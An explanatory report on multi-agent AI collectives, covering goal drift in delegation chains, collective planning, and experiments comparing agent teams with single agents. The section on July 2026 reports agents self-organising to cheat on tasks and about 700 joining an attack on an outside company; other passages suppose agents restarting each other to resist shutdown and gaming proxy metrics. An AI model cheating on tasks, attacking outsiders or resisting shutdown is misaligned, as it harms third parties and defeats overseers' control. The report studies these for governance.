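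Sometimes designers have to give workers more discretion, because the agent doing the work can discover a problem that the planner couldn't see. Cursor's agents had learned to leave central parts of a program alone even when those parts needed changing, so Cursor allowed an agent to make a focused change outside its assigned task if it left a comment explaining why. A scorer should therefore check the logs to see what the workers decide, since neither their place in the hierarchy nor their prompts will show it reliably.

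### Instructions that change on the way

A worker may receive a different answer from the one the orchestrator settled on. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that chains of delegation pass on goals as well as information, and that errors along the way can distort both. They tested the effect on information. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

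That early result came from models that are now old, and the prompts asked for changes of style. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested a task closer to delegation. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as deadlines and who was responsible for what. Six agents restated the brief in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's version. After six handoffs, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. A model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

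*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a conceptual model of such losses. If each handoff loses a share ε of the principal's intent, then k handoffs lose 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. At an assumed loss of 3% per handoff, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Six would leave 83% of the intent, which is close to the best result of Zeng's small model and far below any result of the strong one. Zeng also found that most of the strong model's loss occurred when the first agent put the brief into a new format, whereas the formula applies the same rate of loss to every handoff.

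An orchestrator turns a request into instructions rather than just copying it, and Zeng suggests that severe losses occur when each stage transforms the content. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which the accuracy of delegated work fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transformation with a single handoff in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked four models for sets of facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web. In the others, an orchestrator without web access wrote a query for each item and passed it to a searching agent that ran on the same model. The table gives average accuracy for facts from before and after the models' training data ended.

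| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator has to delegate every item | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator chooses whether to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Single agent without web search | 53% | 1% |

Requiring the orchestrator to delegate barely changed accuracy on older facts but lowered it on newer ones, partly because orchestrators added details from memory to their requests. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked the searching agent when Lord Huron's song of that title was released. The agent correctly answered 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question. When GPT-5 had to delegate and added the kind of work a title referred to, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for newer ones.

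The orchestrator made the searching agent's task more specific, but it had less information than the searching agent would soon have. Passing on only the title would have left the question open until someone had looked it up. Exact instructions can also make an error harder to correct. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked for the release year of a film. The searching agent found evidence of the novel three times but still guessed 1913 for the film, and GPT-5 accepted the guess.

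Information can also get lost when agents report back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 52–54% under delegation. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, but an orchestrator knows about it only if the searching agent mentions it. Cursor's workers report problems to their planners for this reason. Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling the searching agents to report such failures, but the gains were limited.

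The experiment's tasks were small enough for one agent and easy to divide, so there was little to gain from delegating them. Results also varied by model. Qwen, the smallest of the four, did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone in six of eight comparisons. The experiment shows how delegation can distort a request, but its average losses needn't apply to projects that one agent would struggle to finish.

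A message can be distorted even when every name and number in it stays the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models change the apparent certainty of statements they rewrite. On one dataset, most of the change came in the first rewrite. If the clinic's orchestrator writes that patients *may* be missing appointments because reminders arrive late, a planner could pass this on as an established cause. The workers would then fix the reminders without checking whether lateness was the problem.

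A written plan can deteriorate too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that even the best models it tested, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of delegated editing. A short task list should be easier to maintain than the documents tested, which ranged from computer code to music notation. Still, the errors were few but severe, and one such error in a shared plan could mislead many agents.

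People may not notice such changes by reading the result. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found text more polished and credible after 100 rounds of AI transmission, although it conveyed less accurate information. A manager who approves a fluent set of instructions should therefore compare it with the original request.

Agents later in the chain also need the user's original request. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff, and the wrong name was still there at the sixth in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the right name, so even a careful agent could not have restored it. The simplest remedy is to include the user's original words with each instruction, although long requests would take up some of the space that dividing the task was meant to save. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly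 recommends that at least one agent in a chain check against an independent source.

It also recommends "authority attenuation", under which no agent receives wider authority than the agent that delegated to it. This would stop the clinic's sender from changing patients' appointments, but the sender could still text the wrong patients. If the rule is applied too strictly, workers have too little authority to repair a faulty plan. Cursor's workers, for example, need their permission to make changes outside an assigned task to do this.

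### Whose goal the team pursues

A team can receive one goal while its orchestrator works towards another. For example, a clinic's manager might want fewer missed appointments, but the orchestrator might settle on raising the share of patients who confirm by text, because it can measure that every day. The team could then cancel the appointment of anyone who doesn't reply. Fewer patients would miss appointments, but some who would have come would lose their place. If each worker followed its instructions, a check on the workers alone would find nothing wrong.

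Tests can create the same kind of gap. Lin avoided this in the SQLite project by never telling the agents that the test suite existed, so they couldn't adopt passing it as their goal. Cursor also inspected the finished code for shortcuts and uneven work. The Bun agents worked explicitly towards passing Bun's existing tests. They passed them all, but Anthropic reports that 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) surfaced after the new code went in, which developers have since fixed. The tests were a good but incomplete check that Bun still worked as before.

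An assessor can find the orchestrator's goal by reading its plans and the instructions it writes, and by seeing what it gives up when two aims conflict. In the clinic, an orchestrator that kept cancelling appointments after patients complained would probably be pursuing confirmations. Both goals matter for governance, because the manager's request shows what the team was supposed to do, while the orchestrator's goal better predicts what it will do next.

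Some goals may describe the behaviour of a collective but not that of any single system in it. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a large social network, each of which only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike. Together, the bots could subtly but systematically manipulate users' political views. No operator gave them that goal, and no orchestrator need have it.

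The paper doesn't describe a mechanism, but one possibility is that supporters of one party report their opponents' posts more often. A filtering bot removes many of the reported posts, and an engagement bot promotes whichever of the remaining posts get the most replies. Users then see and answer more posts from the party whose supporters report more, so the engagement bot promotes that party even more, and the network's politics shift even though each bot is only doing its own job.

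Hammond and colleagues also judge such goals by how well they predict behaviour. In their example, it may make no sense to treat one termite as trying to build a mound, but that goal fits the whole colony well. The same test could be applied to the bots by changing the circumstances. If the other party's supporters began to report more posts and the feed swung their way, the original shift was probably a by-product of users' habits. If the bots instead adjusted what they filtered and promoted until opinion moved in the old direction again, the political goal would predict something that reporting habits alone would not.

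A group could also acquire a goal because its members depend on one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that self-preservation might arise this way even if no single agent shows it. If every agent in the clinic's team needed the others' work to finish its own, each might restart any other that stopped. The agents would then keep undoing any attempt to shut the team down one agent at a time, even though each was only trying to finish its task.

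Goals that exist only at the level of the group are hard to detect in advance. Methods that look for a goal inside one model may not work for them, and reading every prompt would not reveal them either. The danger is still speculative. Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents when they wrote in 2025.

If the political shift is a goal of the group, the group may have higher goal complexity than any single bot, because it pursues a result across millions of users through many separate actions. If the shift is a by-product and the bots have no other common aim, the group's goal complexity is GC.0. The shift would then count towards the group's efficacy, and could be just as harmful.

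## Long-term planning across changing members

A goal that takes months can outlast every agent that works on it. An agent's run ends when it finishes its assignment, crashes or uses up its budget, and anything it hasn't written down is lost. A collective can carry on with new members, so it might be able to plan further ahead than any of them. Chan and colleagues define long-term planning to include both decisions that depend on one another and long-range predictions. A collective can easily spread such decisions over many members, but a single member usually makes each prediction.

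### How a plan outlasts the planner

Suppose a museum has AI agents catalogue 40,000 photographs. Each agent runs for one day, and the job takes a year. On the first day, an agent learns that a paper conservator will visit in June, and decides that the damaged prints should be catalogued first so that the conservator has a complete list of them.

For this decision to survive, the agent has to write it into a record that later agents read. The record should include the reason, because an agent that reads only "damaged prints first" can't tell in July whether the rule still applies. Unfinished work also needs a handover note that lists what the agent has done, what failed and what remains. Instructions should go to a role rather than to a particular agent, who may have been replaced by the time the message arrives. For example, a note could say "Whoever manages the visit should confirm the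 date by 20 May."

The first agent planned months ahead although it ran for only a day. The length of a run doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can plan, but it does limit how long the agent can follow and correct the plan. If the conservator cancels in April, only an agent running in April can change the order of the work. A collective's main advantage is therefore that it can keep revising a long plan. The record can also preserve mistakes, like the wrong name that survived later handoffs in Zeng's experiment.

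### Time horizons of single models

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI model can handle is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes these figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

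A horizon of 27 hours means that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes people 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

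These figures describe single agents, and multiplying them by the number of members doesn't give a team's horizon, so a hundred agents with a horizon of 27 hours each don't have a joint horizon of 2,700 hours. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could divide them among 1,000 workers. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

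Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a team's horizon were ten times as long as its best member's, the size of the improvement would depend on that member's horizon.

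Handing work on in stages could let a team complete longer projects, but probably by less than it seems. Suppose a project has ten stages in sequence, each as long as the members' horizon, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing any one of them. With one attempt per stage, the team's chance of finishing the project is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a reliable test shows whether a stage has worked, and the team can make seven attempts at each, the chance rises to (1 − 0.5⁷)¹⁰, or about 92%.

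That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, however often earlier ones have failed. This assumption didn't hold when METR tested GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the ten stages were drawn at random from tasks like these, the chance of avoiding any that the model always fails would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Adding more copies of the same model wouldn't raise the collective's chance of success above that. Adding a member with different abilities might, as might a planner that divided a failed stage in a new way.

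The direct way to find a team's horizon is to give the whole team METR's tasks, but the result might not apply to projects like the museum's, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one of the largest collectives so far. About 10,000 agents running at the same time proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. They reached this result about 88 hours after the first agent started.

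Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time. This is an upper bound, because staff moved agents onto the problem partway through. It also measures the amount of work, not how far ahead anyone planned. The total would be the same whether the agents built one long argument together or each tried a separate idea, but the separate attempts would need no more foresight than a single agent has.

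OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents also worked for about 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity, and solved it. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the new result.

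Later, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on in new prompts, including to the group that found the proof. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of their model during the effort, and the work continued. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If all of these came from the 10,000 agents, each sent about 270, or three an hour.

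OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe any roles within the successful group or how its members divided the proof. The agents must have kept track of a long, complicated argument whose steps depended on one another, but a few of them could have done that while the rest tested ideas. OpenAI's staff made the longest-range decisions that the announcement describes, such as which problem to concentrate on and when to share findings between groups. The run is strong evidence of what a large collective can achieve, but much weaker evidence that the collective planned further ahead than its members.

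### The message board of July 2026

Two months earlier, another set of OpenAI agents had organised itself without such direction. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work separately. Investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. Most of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model.

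The agents were mainly trying to cheat on tasks that many of them had found impossible, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the collective reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Within hours, the agents were labelling messages as questions, answers or offers of help, and giving themselves names so that others could reply. They later adopted words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared resources. When the board became crowded, one agent created a directory as its inbox and asked others to leave replies there. Other agents then created their own inboxes, one of which eventually held 124 entries.

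Another agent had created a mailbox about five hours before the first inbox, but nobody used it, and Wijk and colleagues think the two agents had the idea independently. This complicates claims about persistence, because copies of one model may reinvent a practice without learning it from earlier members. OpenAI erased a message board on 6 July that agents had used in June, and agents in the new experiments built another within days.

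About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on findings and unfinished projects. The new agent used the notes to skip an inspection the founder had already done, and became one of the board's main coordinators. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything".

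While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

One line of experiments continued after its first participants had gone. Agents near the end of their runs began the experiments on 9 July, but interest faded after the first wave. The coordinator later read their reports, made the project a priority and appointed new owners, who recruited more volunteers. Early on 11 July, a volunteer, helped by several other agents, obtained more detailed information than the first wave had. The project depended on both the reports and the coordinator, since the reports alone had not kept it going.

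Ownership could also pass to another agent. In one team, a single agent was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared while that agent wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the rules allowed only the owner to write the file. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

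The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a higher-stakes proposal, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD.

Some experiments could end a participant's run or make it fail its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One agent promised to help, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

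Such sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Not every agent put the group first. The agent that first proposed the experiments of 9 July cancelled its own experiment minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which the investigators attribute to both the loss of agents and a lack of useful results. But agents continued to use the board. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice. The collective's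 records and conventions survived the loss of members better than its largest project did.

The investigators couldn't read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was. Their conclusion about what members could have reached alone is also a judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

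### Is persistence a form of planning?

In *The Hermon Moment* (2026), the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues that the July agents produced a new social entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. He says that nobody deliberately created the Board, that its conventions and projects survived changes of membership, that it was one entity with different roles inside it, and that agents treated its rules as reasons to act. He concludes that these features establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

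That places the Board between List's aggregate and corporate categories. List's category of common attitudes, which members share and attribute to one another, may describe part of what happened. For example, a HOLD works best if each agent expects the others to respect it.

A sceptic could reply that the Board was only a store of notes, and that its users wrote like committee members because their training data contained plenty of text about committees. Grinbaum concedes much of this, accepting that words such as "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" come from the training data, that the reasons agents state may not be what caused their behaviour, and that the Board had no unified procedure for making decisions.

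The objection is weaker on vocabulary, because borrowed words can still change behaviour. One agent considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it. The first agent already doubted that the email was appropriate, so the veto may only have settled its doubts, but it does seem to have affected the decision. The 40-second deadline, by contrast, nominally allowed a veto but gave no one a real chance to use it.

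The point about stored notes is harder to answer. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which exist only through people's actions but still constrain those people. A queue at a busy ticket office can last longer than any one person's wait, and the people in it enforce the rule against pushing in, but the queue doesn't plan anything. His verdict could therefore be right even if the collective had no more foresight than its most far-sighted member.

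Better evidence of planning would be a decision that one agent made to help later work and that other agents then carried out or revised. The founder's notes are a modest example, since the founder wrote them so that an agent with more budget left could continue its research. The revived experiments are a better example, because the coordinator chose new owners and had them recruit agents for tests that would help others later.

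Agents often planned ahead individually. Their computers sometimes restarted, and several agents tried to predict when the next restart would happen. One prediction proved wrong. Another agent instead set up an automatic log to show, at the next restart, which of several explanations was right. Wijk and colleagues think the log worked, though they couldn't confirm the details. It could inform other agents even if its author had stopped running, but the plan was still that one agent's.

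The July collective's score therefore depends on which part of Chan and colleagues' definition the scorer uses. The collective linked decisions across agents whose runs ended at different times, so it probably scored above many of its members on dependent decisions. It is less certain that it outscored its highest-scoring member, because some agents ran for days and the clearest joint projects lasted only about as long. The investigators' account contains no evidence that the group predicted further ahead than its best members could.

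Researchers now have a serious candidate for collective agency among advanced AI agents, which Hammond and colleagues did not have in February 2025, but the July collective's persistence alone doesn't establish that it had goals of its own. A scorer could separately record how long a collective's work continues as its members change and how far ahead the collective plans. The museum's catalogue could score high on the first measure even if every agent after the first only took the next photograph from the pile.

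## Experiments comparing collectives of language models with their members

The investigators of the July 2026 collective had to estimate what one of its agents could have achieved alone, because nobody had tested an agent that way. Other researchers have run controlled experiments in which a team and a single agent attempt the same tasks. Whether the team does better often depends on which single agent they compare it with.

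### Three comparisons

Suppose four agents each attempt the same 100 tasks alone and solve 40, 50, 60 and 70 of them. As a team, they solve 62. The team uses as much computing as the four solo attempts combined, and with that much computing the best agent could solve 76 tasks by itself.

| Rival | Tasks the rival solves | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|
| The average member | 55 | Wins by 7 |
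| The best member | 70 | Loses by 8 |
| The best member with the whole team's computing budget | 76 | Loses by 14 |

A paper that reported only the comparison with the average member would make this team look like a success.

Comparing a collective with its best member comes closest to testing whether it can be more agentic than any of its members. Comparing them at equal budgets helps explain any gain. If a team outscores its best member only because it uses ten times as much computing, it is still more capable than that member, and a regulator would still have to deal with it. But its owner could get a similar result by giving one agent more computing, so rules that applied only to teams would miss an equally capable system.

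Many teams consist of copies of one model, whose scores differ mainly by chance. The average member of such a team performs almost as well as the best one, so when researchers choose a baseline to compare with the team, the baseline's budget matters most.

### Failure to defer to the expert

Human teams generally match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of four language models do the same. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire. Only one agent, the expert, knew the US Coast Guard's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 56% more error than the expert's own. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, using prompts they had tuned to encourage deference, the team still had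 59% more error.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised. In a similar task about a crash on the moon, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated suits. Another agent praised the arguments on both sides and proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromising may also limit the harm from a bad member, because an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest.

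Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five benchmarks to teams of different models, drawn from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team without a hint | Team told who is strongest on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
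| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's main result is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their "best member", a hypothetical agent that is right whenever any member is right. Teams without a hint were clearly worse than the best actual model only on MATH-500. The other differences were one or two points on 100 questions, which could easily be chance.

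Teams with the hint beat the best model on four of the five benchmarks. A real team wouldn't have this help, because the researchers identified the strongest member for each question by checking which models got it right. But the result shows that the members knew different things, and that a team could beat its best member if it could tell whose answer to trust.

### Tasks that split into parallel parts

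Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. (This is not the Kim group that measured correlated errors.) The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and roughly the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

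| Tasks | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| Command-line jobs | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 35 |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its subtasks don't depend on one another. One agent can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these subtasks in sequence and tends to run out of budget before it has searched widely.

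Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The worst-performing kind of team, in which agents worked separately and a program joined their answers, solved only 17% of these tasks. Across all tasks and team structures, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

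Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. But it is only a rough guide, because on the office tasks the best kind of team did slightly better than single agents, which solved 63%. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

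The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. If the threshold is roughly right, stronger models should benefit from teammates on fewer of the same tasks. This fits a recent result in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), which compared a team with a single agent, both running GPT-6.1 Sol. Their plans had identical costs for five power systems, and the team's plans cost slightly more for three others.

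Customer service also seems to suit single agents, perhaps because each step depends on what the customer says or does next. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the single agent was more accurate and cheaper than the team of agents in 11 of the 12 settings with price data. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, the team scored 16 points lower than the single agent on airline requests. The team had a tighter limit on computing, but a similar limit lowered the single agent's score by only about 7 points, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

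### Extra computing mistaken for teamwork

A team of five agents that debate for two rounds makes about ten calls to a model, so comparing it with one answer from one agent isn't a fair test of debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with results from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent answers once | 67.0% |
| Five agents answer, then debate | 71.5% |
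| Five agents answer, then vote without debating | 74.7% |

The agents would have done better by voting on the answers they gave before the debate than by debating, which appears to add 4.5 points. Voting also uses less computing because it skips the debate.

In many of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, teams lost their advantage over a single agent when the single agent could also produce several answers and combine them. This happened in 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one ordinary answer from a single agent. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single agents that had either repeated samples or a budget matched to the team's.

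There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If every agent has the same information, their messages can't contain new information about the answer. Discussion can help an agent use that information better, but so can more thinking or more attempts by a single agent.

A team has an advantage in information only when its members hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one tossed coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins gives no information about the answer, but seeing all three settles it. The agents still have to share what they know and interpret it correctly, which can be difficult. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

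*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require a chain of facts, when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. It argues that passing work between agents loses information that a single agent keeps.

In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested the popular combination of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. They improved the agents' prompts automatically, using the same total number of model calls for the team as for a single agent. The team then completed 103 of 134 tasks and the single agent completed 101, a difference easily explained by chance, although the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The automatic process left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.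 All three roles used the same 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, so a stronger model might make better use of a critic.

### Small teams that win at equal budgets

Teams do better on long tasks where a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on 12 such tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips and writing computer-checked proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Team members had no assigned roles but could read and post notes on a shared forum. A team's score was the best result any member submitted.

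On a machine-learning task, classifying the nodes of a network, an agent working alone averaged 52.1 points out of 100. The best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The team passes all three comparisons, since the ten separate agents had the same budget as the team, and the best of their scores is a generous estimate of how well the team's best member would do alone. Teams of ten also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven other tasks.

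Larger teams were not always better. With 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both, by 8% to 30%. They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σa_N

where a_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

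On the classification task, single agents have a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten have a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The teams' higher mean more than makes up for the smaller gain from choosing among fewer attempts. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its mean, which fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents.

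The formula is approximate because scores on several tasks were far from normally distributed. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it correctly predicted whether teams or single agents would do better.

These results also complicate scoring a collective by its size. Ten teams that never communicate are separate systems under the interaction test for copies of one model, even if a program later picks the best result. By that test, the most successful arrangement of 100 agents was usually ten small collectives rather than one large one.

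On the classification task, adding a second agent helped more than doubling the session length. Extending one agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7 points, while pairing two agents for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. But the advantage of teams depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that a single agent could already do well.

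*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports another case in which a team outperformed a single agent at equal cost. With $300 each, a single agent running Claude Opus 5.5 made a program 1.65 times as fast, and a team using the same model made it 2.13 times as fast. In a later test with a 20-hour deadline, the team again produced the faster program, but spent $509 while the single agent spent $200. Working in parallel lets a team spend more before a deadline, which can matter in practice even when it makes the comparison unequal.

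*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) examines which team members are worth their cost, though it doesn't give teams and single agents equal budgets. The agents had to recreate programs by running the originals and reading the documentation, without seeing the code. Teams running GPT-5.6 Sol beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Most of the benefit came from agents that explored the original program before the team wrote any code. A team that used its workers only for this planning stage did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost.

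Cheaper models were good enough for that exploration, but when these models wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead agent alone. On tasks that already provided the program's structure, help with writing the code mattered most. Extra agents therefore seem to help most at the stage that is holding up the work.

An orchestrator doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that teams with a manager did worse than teams of equals, but Cursor's browser project improved when planners replaced equal-status agents. The tasks may explain the difference, because Cursor's agents had to build one program whose parts fitted together, while each agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment could try to beat the best score so far.

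### Coordination costs and the spread of errors

Coordination leaves agents with less of their budget for the task. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with an orchestrator took 27.7, and a team whose workers could also talk to one another took 44.3. Since the total budget was fixed, agents in the teams could reason much less in each turn. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens used per agent to build web applications fell as the team grew to around eight agents, then rose.

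Errors can also spread between agents. Kim and colleagues report that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams whose orchestrator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures recorded in the teams' logs, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance in the researchers' statistical model.

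Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a formula for when discussion spreads more errors than it corrects. Let c be the chance that a round of discussion turns a wrong agent right, and m the chance that it turns a right agent wrong. Accuracy falls if the share of agents who are right at the start is above

c / (c + m)

Suppose c is 20% and m is 10%, which makes the threshold 67%. If 80% of the agents start out right, discussion corrects 4% of the group and misleads 8%, so accuracy drops to 76%. If only half start out right, discussion corrects 10% and misleads 5%, so accuracy rises to 55%. This is one possible reason strong agents gain less from teammates. The formula assumes that c and m don't depend on how many agents are right. That is unlikely in a real discussion, where a lone dissenter has a harder time.

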